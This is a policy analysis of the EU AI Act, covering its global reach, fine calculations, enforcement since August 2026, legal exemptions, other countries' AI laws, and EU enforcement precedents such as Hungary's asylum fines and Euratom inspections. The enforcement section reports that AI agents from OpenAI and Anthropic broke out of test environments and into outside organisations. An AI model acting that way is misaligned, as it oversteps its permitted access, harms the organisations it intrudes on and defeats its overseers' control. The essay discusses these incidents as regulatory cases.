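An AI developer cannot escape the EU's AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the rules depend on where it offers the model, and its European customers stay where they are. A bank, by contrast, can avoid a strict financial rule by booking a deal in another country. European customers also have few local alternatives of comparable quality, so many would probably accept a higher price or a later release. The Act cannot stop a developer from withholding a product from Europe.

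**Products that are hard to split by market.** Frontier models are hard to split in some respects but not in others. Training a second large model just for Europe would be very expensive, so a rule that affects training will tend to apply worldwide. Security measures are also hard to limit to Europe, because the same weights are used in Frankfurt and Virginia and a thief needs only one copy. If testers in Europe find a dangerous capability, the model has it in every other market too. But a developer can easily vary its filters, user notices and release dates by country, and it can send incident reports only to the AI Office.

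Siegmann and Anderljung were cautious about large general-purpose models, which they called foundation models. They thought a de facto effect was possible if compliance required fundamental changes to a model, or if developers wanted their customers' products to meet EU rules by default. They wrote before the EU added specific duties for these models. Now that those duties are in force, the five conditions make it more likely that the EU's security and testing requirements will spread worldwide, but they give much less reason to expect a company to delay an American launch because it is not ready in Europe.

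### A developer with €20 billion in turnover

Suppose a developer outside Europe has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. Its maximum fine is 3% of that, or €600 million. All the figures in this example are invented except the 3% rate. Each year the company sells €4 billion of services in the EU and makes a profit of €1 billion there before compliance, which costs €100 million. It would have trained its models whatever it decided about the EU, so training costs do not affect that decision. Suppose also that the Commission fines it at most once a year.

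| Choice | Annual profit from the EU |
|---|---|
| Stay and comply | €900 million |
| Leave the EU | €0 |
| Stay, ignore the rules and escape punishment | €1 billion |
| Stay, ignore the rules and pay the maximum fine | €400 million |
| The same, with the model off the market all year | −€600 million |

Leaving makes no sense for this company. Ignoring the rules saves €100 million but risks a €600 million fine, so complying is cheaper if the chance of the maximum fine is above about 17%. If the Commission would also take the model off the market for a year, the possible loss rises to €1.6 billion, and complying is cheaper if the chance of both penalties is above about 6%. The power to withdraw a model can therefore matter more than the fine. The number of staff at the AI Office also matters, because it affects how likely a breach is to be discovered.

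Fines stop being effective if compliance is very expensive. No good estimate of compliance costs exists for frontier models, but Siegmann and Anderljung report estimates for "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software. The Commission expected its draft rules to add 6–10% to investment in these systems, and an earlier study for the Commission put the figure as high as 17%. At 17%, the developer would pay €850 million to comply if it spent €5 billion a year on development. It would still make €150 million by complying, which is better than leaving. But it would make €400 million by ignoring the rules, even if it were certain to receive the maximum fine, so only the threat of forced withdrawal could make it comply.

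The company must then decide what to do in the rest of the world. If applying the European safeguards everywhere would cost €50 million and maintaining a separate version would cost €80 million, it will apply them everywhere. But if European checks take an extra month, and waiting a month elsewhere would cost €300 million in lost sales, it will launch elsewhere first, with the same safeguards.

A developer with the same turnover but only €400 million in EU sales might make a profit of €100 million there, just enough to pay for compliance. Its maximum fine would still be €600 million, or six years of European profit. A fine based on worldwide turnover strongly deters companies that need the European market, but it may lead those with few European customers to leave.

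### Enforcement since August 2026

The first serious cases arose before the Commission could act on them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. A testing partner of Anthropic had misconfigured the environment, giving Claude real internet access instead of a simulation (KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). On 31 July, two days before its powers began, the Commission said it was already in talks with both companies (The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

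The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. She said some developers received none because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

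The Commission then turned to the break-ins, calling a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Virkkunen told the members that the requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether developers' models are kept in environments the models cannot break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient.

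The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both companies had replied by 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined any developer under the rules for general-purpose models.

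In four months, the EU has legally required two American frontier developers to explain their safety failures, which no UN body can do, but the EU has not yet shown that it can make them change anything.

There is also little evidence that developers have changed their practices worldwide because of the Act. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers are implementing the code of practice. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so it is hard to know what they would have done without the code. The clearest worldwide benefit comes from requiring providers to publish a summary of training content, which anyone, anywhere can read.

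Labels on AI-generated content might also spread beyond the EU. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on marking such content. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that companies would keep the labels elsewhere, because removing them could look dishonest.

AI companies have delayed or withheld products in Europe, though mostly for reasons other than the AI Act. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months after most other countries, and in 2024 Meta withheld some Llama models that could interpret images. Privacy law was the main issue in both cases. Bertuzzi expects some of the most advanced models to arrive a few weeks late under the AI Act, while companies finish their compliance work. A delay of a few weeks would hurt European businesses, but much less than losing the product altogether.

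### Models that companies keep to themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers quoted in the press say this covers the tests in which the agents escaped. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes.

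According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

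The better reading depends partly on the model. If a company already sells the model in Europe, an exemption for work done before release gives the company little protection. If the model is an unreleased prototype, the company's case is much stronger, because the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of general-purpose models, and the prototype may not yet count as one. The Court of Justice has not decided the question.

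The same gap affects models that a company never releases. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission adds that an exception for purely internal use does not cover systemic-risk models. A frontier model that runs part of a company's European service would therefore probably fall under the Act, but one used only inside an American or Chinese laboratory to help design its successor probably would not, even though many researchers worry most about that use.

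The Act applies even less to government projects, because it leaves military and national security uses to other rules. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) calls these exemptions a "double blind spot". A global regulator would need powers in both areas, which the EU cannot acquire by regulating sales.

### Dependence on American suppliers

The EU can order a company to withdraw a model, but it cannot make a foreign government allow the model's sale. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos. Anthropic responded by disabling both, as its critic Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wrote in Persuasion. According to Bertuzzi, concern about the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks prompted the controls.

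Europe had already depended on Anthropic's goodwill for access to Mythos, which the company held back from wide release in April because of those same abilities. European officials wanted to know what the model could do to their networks, but had to wait until Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Virkkunen said in June that from August the AI Office would be able to require access where necessary. That power applies only to models that fall under the Act, and a developer that offers a model only to a few American customers can argue that the model has not entered the EU market.

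Europe's dependence on foreign models also weakens the Commission's strongest penalty, which is taking a model off the market. If it did this to a leading model, European companies would immediately lose the products they had built on it, while their American competitors could keep using it. For now, a company may reasonably doubt that the Commission would order a full withdrawal. The Commission could impose smaller restrictions, such as blocking one dangerous function, and it would have more freedom to act if Europe had stronger developers of its own.

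### American trade pressure

President Trump accuses the EU of using its digital laws to target American companies. In December 2025 his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed those laws, from entering the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that Trump also threatened tariffs over an EU fine on Google. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American commercial interests.

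In the example above, the Commission might collect €600 million from an American developer, but a small retaliatory tariff on the EU's exports to the United States, which are worth hundreds of billions of euros a year, would cost European companies far more. Such a tariff would also cost the United States money, and the Commission has continued to investigate American companies despite the threats. But the companies can see that each fine has political consequences for the EU, so they may expect lower fines than the law allows.

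The two planned investigations will test this. American officials may find it harder than usual to call them protectionist, because OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted the break-ins and Hugging Face is an American company.

### What the Omnibus delayed

The EU has also postponed part of the Act itself. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The law's preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

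A high-risk system that enters the market before the new start date for its duties is exempt from them unless the company later makes significant changes to its design. Companies therefore have an incentive to launch early, although some rules for public authorities are stricter.

The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

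The delay sets back the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the clearest de facto effect among high-risk products, particularly medical devices and some software for managing workers. Companies now have one or two more years before they need to redesign those products for Europe, so nobody can yet check the part of the forecast Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about. Companies may also learn from the delay to wait and lobby when a deadline approaches. The EU tried to prevent that by setting fixed dates instead of making the deadlines depend on when the standards are completed.

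### Enforcing existing law instead of waiting for a treaty

AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin organisation that criticised the Call for Control as too slow, considers laws like the AI Act the better tool. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that politicians misunderstand the problem. According to cash.ch, he believes society is losing control of the companies that make AI rather than of the technology itself, and that governments already know how to control companies.

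Events since August give him some support. OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer the Commission's questions within months of the break-ins, despite the American government's opposition to global regulation. Spielkamp's call for prison sentences is harder to put into practice. Laws against computer attacks usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against an executive whose company's agent broke out of a test. The AI Act is more useful here because it allows fines for negligence.

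The best reply to Spielkamp is that existing law reaches a company only through its business in places that enforce the law. If a developer trains a dangerous model in the United States or China and uses it only in its own laboratory, the EU may have no legal power over it. The same is true of a military project. Spielkamp also wants the American government to act against its own leading companies, which it has shown little willingness to do. If an uncontrolled model caused harm worldwide, Europeans would suffer even if nobody had offered it for sale in Europe. Only an agreement that included the countries where developers train such models could close that gap.

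Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, thinks the EU should use its market size and regulatory experience to start a global organisation. She would limit it at first to preventing catastrophes, and leave out human rights and other values on which governments disagree. Its members would include states and companies. The organisation would keep a central register of the interfaces through which other software connects to advanced models, and could suspend access for anyone who broke its rules.

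Bayer's plan would extend supervision to countries that the AI Act influences only indirectly. But a company that uses a model only on its own machines does not need a public interface, so controls on that interface would miss some of the models the EU also misses. A treaty would fully resolve Spielkamp's objection only if it covered the training of models, and the United States and China have shown no sign of accepting that.

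## Whether other governments have copied EU AI law

If other governments wrote the EU's rules into national law, developers outside Europe could face those rules at home. This would be the de jure Brussels effect, and it would considerably strengthen the EU's position. If Brazil, Japan and South Korea each had their own version of Article 55, a company that left the European market would still have the same duties in those countries, and several regulators could share the work of checking compliance.

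### What counts as copying

Two countries can have similar laws without either having copied the other. They may have reached the same answer to the same problem, or used the same source. For example, the EU and the Council of Europe both took their definitions of an AI system largely from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. If another country uses the OECD's wording too, that is no evidence of EU influence.

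Features that a legislature would be unlikely to invent independently are better evidence. The AI Act has several:

- a list of banned uses, such as social scoring
- a "high-risk" category based on what a system is used for
- a separate class of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP
- fines set as a share of worldwide turnover

A law that contains most of these provisions probably draws on EU law. The penalties matter as much as the duties, because a company may ignore a duty if the fine is trivial.

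The most detailed comparison so far is by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They coded individual provisions, as they stood on 30 July 2026, in the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer. They acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the AI Act, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete. Their sample leaves out Vietnam, Kazakhstan and the American states.

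### How EU privacy law spread

The usual benchmark is the GDPR, which many governments have imitated, though the number depends on how similar a law must be to count as an imitation. The most useful figure comes from Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who has long tracked privacy laws. By 2023 he had counted 42 countries that had passed such laws since 2017, and he judged almost all of the laws strongly influenced by the GDPR, according to MLex's *The GDPR at five*. The number of imitators is probably higher now. The count also leaves out countries that revised older laws to bring them closer to the GDPR, and in *Global data privacy laws 2025* Greenleaf concludes that revisions have become more important than new laws.

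Counts of countries with data privacy laws are much larger. Greenleaf counts 172 as of March 2025 (*172 countries with data privacy laws*), while Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey count 144 (*Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*). Neither total shows how many countries copied the EU, because both include the EU's own members and countries that legislated long before the GDPR, such as Sweden, which passed the first national law in 1973.

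The EU rewarded countries whose laws came close to its own. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe, but the Commission can lift the restriction for a country whose protection it judges "adequate". Companies can then send data there without extra safeguards, such as special contracts. Brazil is the latest country to qualify. In 2018 it passed a law modelled partly on the GDPR, and in September 2025 the Commission opened the adequacy procedure. European data protection authorities confirmed that the two systems were closely aligned, and in January 2026 each side recognised the other's protection (Kanstinger 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). A German company can now send staff records to a Brazilian payroll firm much as it would to one in Portugal.

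Before South Korea got EU adequacy status, it strengthened its privacy law in 2020 and put enforcement under a single authority. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, credits that amendment with earning the Commission's approval. Adequacy status also gives a government a reason not to weaken its law later, because the Commission reviews Brazil's status every four years, according to Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*. Britain's status needed renewal in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*.

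But adequacy can't be the whole explanation. Duball counts only 16 decisions besides Brazil's, and some, such as Argentina's and Israel's, are older than the GDPR. Nigeria wrote a law close to the GDPR but has no adequacy decision. Some governments wanted better access to the EU market or hoped to join the EU, and others probably found it easier to adapt a tested law than to write a new one.

Copying a law is also easier than enforcing it. CEPA's country notes describe Egypt's law as nearly useless because Egypt had no regulator to apply it. In 2022 Indonesia passed a law similar in many ways to the GDPR, but by mid-2025 it had still not set up its supervisory body. Counting the countries that have copied the GDPR therefore overstates its practical effect, and counting AI laws could mislead in the same way.

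### Whether the AI Act offers a comparable reward

The AI Act offers other governments very little in return for copying it. The GDPR controls data that leaves Europe, so the Commission can grant or withhold permission to transfer data to a particular country. The AI Act controls products that enter Europe, and it has no procedure for exempting companies from countries with equivalent laws. A Korean developer selling in Germany would still have all its duties under the AI Act even if Korean law were identical.

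Article 39 of the Act offers the closest thing to a reward for copying it. If a country has signed an agreement with the EU, its testing bodies can be authorised to certify high-risk systems for the European market, which could save exporters time and money. But the testing bodies would apply EU rules, so their government would not have to copy those rules into its own law.

Countries that want to join the EU have a stronger incentive than others to copy the AI Act, because they must eventually adopt it along with most other EU law. For other countries, the main benefit of copying is that companies can use the same paperwork to comply with both laws. A government can get much of that benefit by copying only the parts it likes.

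### The laws compared

| Law | Status | Resembles the AI Act | Departs from it | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Stricter rules for sensitive uses; a compute threshold | No list of banned uses; very low fines | Safety duties above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Risk tiers; checks on high-risk systems | Simpler tiers; much of the law promotes industry | No compute threshold |
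| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Risk tiers; bans on manipulation and social scoring | Small fines | No compute threshold |
| Brazil | Bill, not passed by 30 July 2026 | Banned and high-risk uses; systemic-risk duties | Payment for copyrighted training data; capped fines | Would cover them |
| Japan | In force since 2025 | Almost nothing | No penalties | No binding duties |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports | Covers only frontier models, including internal use | Above 10²⁶ operations |
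| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | Reports due within 72 hours | Much the same as California |

**South Korea** has the rules for frontier models most similar to the EU's. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU and South Korea use a capability threshold, or let officials designate a model, to decide which models their rules cover. South Korea requires developers of models above its threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. But its threshold is ten times as high as the EU's, so its rules cover fewer models.

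The Korean duties are also less specific. According to Schwab and colleagues, the law does not name any catastrophic risk, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, and neither the law nor its decree sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents. In the summer of 2026, officials were consulting on further rules for the largest models. Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether South Korea makes developers evaluate their models. In their detailed findings, they count Article 30 of the Korean law as a binding duty to do so, but in their abstract they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU has one. The abstract seems right, because under Article 30 companies only have to make an effort to have high-impact systems tested or certified.

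South Korea's AI law differs most from the EU's in its penalties. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €18,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, more than 30,000 times as much.

Vietnam and Kazakhstan copied a different part of the AI Act. Both sort AI systems by risk, and Kazakhstan's bans closely resemble the EU's. These similarities are too specific to be accidental. But in both countries, the duties depend mainly on what a system is used for, so a hospital's diagnostic software may face strict rules while a developer that trains a frontier model has no special duty to test it for dangerous capabilities. Vietnam's rules for high-risk systems took effect 21 months before the EU's are due to.

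**Brazil's** bill follows the EU more fully than any law in the table. It bans some uses, sets rules for high-risk uses and imposes duties for models with systemic risk. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but it was still before the Chamber of Deputies when Schwab and colleagues closed their survey. The bill leaves important details open, such as the deadline for reporting a serious incident, which a sectoral authority would set later. Brazil already has a binding 72-hour deadline for incidents involving generative AI, but it applies only within the courts.

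Chile's bill has done worse. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* cites Chile's legislature as an example of one following the Act. But two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected the bill to go no further in its present form. One said academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings, and both said the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it.

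**Japan** chose a different approach, with a law that promotes AI development and asks companies to cooperate with the government but doesn't penalize those that don't. Companies may face more pressure than the law suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that firms understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a 2026 guideline requires companies that supply generative AI to the government to test their systems. Still, the guideline binds only companies that want government contracts, and Japan did not take it from the EU.

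American states have the strictest rules for frontier AI outside Europe. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York amended its law to bring it close to California's, and Illinois lawmakers have also considered rules for frontier models.

These laws overlap with the AI Act but don't appear to copy it. California's law has no high-risk category or list of banned uses. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, before the EU had agreed its own. South Korea uses the same figure, so the AI Act may not have been its only model. The requirement to publish a safety framework also has a common source, since leading developers had promised such frameworks in Seoul in 2024. Schwab and colleagues note that California's central terms, "catastrophic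 risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in EU law.

California goes further than the EU in one important respect. Large developers must send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The AI Act probably doesn't cover those models if they never reach the European market. California can also regulate OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta directly because they are based there. But its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company with billions in revenue.

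### Whether the EU's influence is fading

Bradford's theory gives two reasons to expect more copying. Companies that already follow EU rules may lobby their own governments to adopt them, so that local competitors bear the same costs. Foreign legislators can also use the EU's law as a ready-made text. Vietnam and Kazakhstan are evidence for the second reason, because both borrowed from the AI Act with no prospect of an adequacy decision. There is less evidence for the first. In Chile, companies opposed the country's version of the Act. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that 47% of the firms that cite the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, but these firms don't necessarily follow it.

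CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* argues that few governments have copied the AI Act. It singles out Peru, which has two AI laws that resemble the Act but, according to analysts, lacks the means to oversee them. It also found that Canada and Brazil were drafting similar rules. Canada's bill died in January 2025, and a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to help companies bring AI to market. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

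The comparison with the GDPR needs care because the AI Act is only two and a half years old. Greenleaf's 42 countries passed laws at a rate of six to seven a year, or about 16 in two and a half years. The AI Act has four clear imitators among the countries discussed here, on a generous count that includes South Korea and Peru. There may be others, but probably not the dozen more needed to match the GDPR's rate. The GDPR also had a head start because it built on a 1995 EU directive that many countries had already followed.

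The EU's own hesitation has probably contributed to these failures, but it can't explain most of them. A government that copied the high-risk rules in 2025 adopted duties that the EU then postponed until December 2027 or later, so it has no European experience to learn from. But Canada's bill died ten months before the Commission proposed a delay, and Chile's ran into opposition at home. American pressure is a more plausible cause, though American policy is mixed. The Trump administration favours light regulation, but CEPA's *The Washington Effect* notes that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.

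ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that EU rules spread to other countries without democratic participation by the people they affect and without regard for local conditions. ITIF is an American think tank that generally favours lighter technology regulation, but not only opponents of regulation worry about local conditions. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports concerns that poorer countries may import rules that do not suit their economies or that they cannot enforce. Egypt's and Indonesia's privacy laws show that the concern about enforcement is justified. The objection about democracy is weaker for AI, because legislators in Brazil have debated their bill for more than three years and critics in Chile gave their views at public hearings.

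Some legal scholars object that a country that copies the AI Act without institutions like the EU's may adopt its procedures but get little of its protection. The Act is largely a product-safety law, under which many companies check their own systems against technical standards. In the EU, courts and a charter of fundamental rights back up the law.

The provision-by-provision comparison supports parts of both cases. EU influence persists in the categories governments use for everyday AI, such as high-risk and prohibited uses, but is weak on frontier models. Schwab and colleagues found that no country in their sample had adopted the EU's class of general-purpose AI models by name. They also found no binding duty outside the EU for model providers to report serious incidents.

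Smaller countries have a good reason to leave the regulation of frontier models to the EU. If the developer in the earlier example makes a profit of €10 million a year in a smaller country, it would do better to leave once that country's rules cost it more than that. The country would also need experts to check what the company tells it. Switzerland seems to have reached this conclusion, since an expert who reviewed its entry for Schwab and colleagues attributed its lack of AI rules to reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU.

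But a small country could require much less of developers, such as copies of the evaluations and incident reports they prepare for the Commission. This would cost a company almost nothing and give the government a legal right to information it now gets only if the company or the Commission chooses to share it.

The lack of national law on frontier models would also make a global treaty harder to write, because negotiators often start from rules that several countries already have. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in their sample, of which 90 concern how people use AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. They compared the prohibitions with the dangers most often proposed for an international ban, and found one on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

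## Whether the EU's way of binding its members could work elsewhere

Few governments have copied the EU's AI rules, but they could still copy how its members bind themselves. The 27 member states accept laws they may have voted against, and a court that can fine them for breaking those laws. Under most treaties, a state can avoid a new rule by refusing its consent, but an EU member gave much of that consent when it joined. A global AI regulator would need some of the same power over its members.

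### How an EU rule binds a government that opposes it

Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, in which ministers represent the national governments, must both approve it. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. As many as 12 governments can therefore lose a vote and still have to apply the law. Members have kept unanimity for a few subjects, including tax, most foreign policy and the long-term budget.

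A government that lost the vote might ignore the law at home. Two early judgments of the EU's Court of Justice made that much harder. In the first, *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), a Dutch company had imported a chemical from West Germany and objected to an increase in the customs duty, which the founding treaty forbade. The Court ruled that the company could rely on the treaty in a Dutch court, although only states had signed it. Lawyers call this direct effect. In a sentence that Dispute Resolution Germany quotes, the judges said the states had limited their sovereign rights, "albeit within limited fields".

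The second judgment, *Costa v ENEL* (1964), concerned an Italian law that nationalised the electricity industry. Mańko (2024) explains that Italy's parliament had passed the law after the treaty, so the Court had to decide whether a newer national law could override an older European rule. It ruled that European law comes first. The treaties still do not state this principle, known as primacy. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, governments only restated it in a declaration attached to a later treaty.

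The two rulings allow ordinary national judges to enforce EU law against their own authorities, as Maastricht University's *Van Gend en Loos case* explains. If a member state passed a law excusing its leading AI developer from reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, a judge in that country would have to disregard the exemption in any case where it came up. The government could defy the Commission with fairly minor consequences, but defying its own courts would cause a crisis at home.

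If national courts don't solve the problem, the Commission can begin infringement proceedings. It sends a letter of formal notice, to which the government usually has two months to reply, and then a formal request to comply (European Commission, *Stages of an infringement procedure*). It can then take the state to the Court of Justice. A state that loses must comply without delay. If it doesn't, the Commission can return to the Court after one more written warning and ask it to impose a lump sum, a daily penalty or both.

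### Hungary's refusal to change its asylum rules

In December 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Hungary had unlawfully restricted access to asylum, detained applicants in border zones and removed migrants without the required safeguards. Viktor Orbán's government closed the zones but required most applicants to first declare at a Hungarian embassy that they intended to seek asylum. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay in complying. The daily sum was about 60 times what the Commission had proposed. In its press release *Asylum policy* (2024), the Court called the breach "unprecedented and extremely serious".

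Viktor Orbán refused to pay Hungary's fines for breaking EU asylum rules, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary (Arab News' *Hungary refuses to pay fines for breaking EU asylum rules*). By 21 October 2026 the total had reached €1.06 billion, including 860 daily penalties (Portfolio's *Napi egymillió euró ég el Magyarországon*, 2026). Few international bodies can collect a fine from a government that won't pay, but the EU can because it pays most of its members large sums in farm and regional subsidies.

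But Hungary still had not fully complied. The daily penalty comes to €365 million a year, less than 0.2% of the country's economic output, and Orbán evidently thought his border policy was worth more than that. The EU also froze much larger sums over corruption and the rule of law, about €17 billion at one point, according to European Newsroom. Fortune (2025) reported that Hungary permanently lost €1.04 billion of this at the end of 2024.

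Hungarian voters removed Orbán in April 2026. His successor, Péter Magyar, soon agreed with the Commission on reforms that would release €16.4 billion, but he did not change the asylum rules. On 9 November he said that he could not accept the Court's decision (TASR's *Magyar chce riešiť dennú pokutu za porušenie azylových pravidiel*). He also expects a refund of the fine "since the budget requires a unanimous decision" (Zsiros 2026, *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU*). A member under sanctions can thus use its remaining veto to bargain over the sanctions.

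A settlement over Hungary's €1 million-a-day migration fine may be close. One option was to let two temporary Hungarian laws expire, although experts doubted this would satisfy the Court (Euronews, *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines*, 2026). On 2 December a member of parliament from Magyar's party said the fine could end soon, but the Commission still insisted on full compliance (Euronews, *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines*, 2026).

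The EU can impose a harsher political penalty by suspending a member's voting rights, but only after all the other governments agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. The European Parliament started that procedure against Hungary in 2018, and ministers had still not closed it in June 2026 (Wahl, 2026, *Hungary*).

In Hungary's case, three and a half years passed between the first judgment and the fine, long enough for 14 training runs of three months each. The Court can move faster when it issues an emergency order, but in Poland's case a penalty still took about as long as one training run. In July 2021 the Court told Poland to suspend a disciplinary body for judges, and that October it imposed a penalty of €1 million a day for not doing so. It halved the penalty in 2023, after Poland had changed some of the rules.

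EU law can also restrict how members vote in other organisations. In January 2026 the Court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by voting against the EU's common position on cannabis in a UN commission. Wahl notes that the Court relied on the EU's exclusive power over international measures that may affect its common rules. The AI Act also contains common rules, so an EU government that disliked a future AI treaty might not be free to oppose the EU's common position on matters the Act covers.

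### The right to leave

A government that won't accept these constraints can leave the EU, and the other members can't veto its exit. Under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, it notifies the others and then has two years to negotiate its departure, unless everyone agrees to an extension. EU law stops applying to it when the withdrawal agreement takes effect or the time runs out. Britain gave notice in March 2017, left in January 2020 and followed most EU rules until the end of that year.

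The right to leave probably makes it easier for governments to accept majority voting, because no member has to submit to it forever. Requiring two years' notice in an AI treaty would also keep inspectors in place much longer than the three months' notice in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would give the other members time to respond. A government in a hurry might expel the inspectors anyway, but it would then be openly breaching the treaty.

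### Euratom's inspectors

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is the closest regional precedent for supervising a dangerous technology. Six countries founded it by treaty in 1957, and all EU members now belong to it. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and check civil nuclear material inside member states.

Companies that use uranium or plutonium must declare what they have and what they intend to do with it. Inspectors then verify that nobody has diverted it to another use. The treaty gives them access at all times to the relevant places, records and staff. If someone refuses them access, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for a warrant, and the president must decide within three days. In an urgent case, the Commission can order the inspection itself and seek approval afterwards.

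Euratom can also punish companies directly. It can issue a warning, withdraw assistance, take away nuclear material or put a company under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel plant, ANF Lingen, under outside administration after the plant sent undeclared uranium to the United States.

An AI inspectorate with Euratom's powers could enter a data centre within days and take over the management of a company that hid a training run. The Euratom Treaty also makes the Community the legal owner of the most sensitive nuclear material, while companies keep the right to use it. Governments could in theory apply the same arrangement to AI chips, though it would be hard to persuade companies that had already paid for them.

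Euratom has large gaps, however. It does not inspect material that a state has assigned to defence, so it has never stopped France from keeping nuclear weapons. Its safeguards inspectors check where material goes, while national authorities inspect the safety of reactors. An AI inspectorate based on Euratom could confirm that a company was using its chips as declared, but it would not inspect military projects or judge whether the company's models were safe.

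An AI inspectorate that covered only Europe would find few chips to inspect. But Euratom shows how a regional inspectorate can fit into a global one. Since the 1970s, Euratom and IAEA inspectors have shared the work in Europe, so governments have not had to choose between the two.

### The conditions that made it possible

**Economic interdependence** gives EU members a strong reason to stay in the union. They send roughly 60% of their goods exports to one another, and few governments want to lose access to that market over a single law. By contrast, the United States sent only about 7% of its goods exports to China in 2024. The two countries depend on each other for some critical goods, such as advanced chips and rare earths, but each government treats this as a weakness to reduce.

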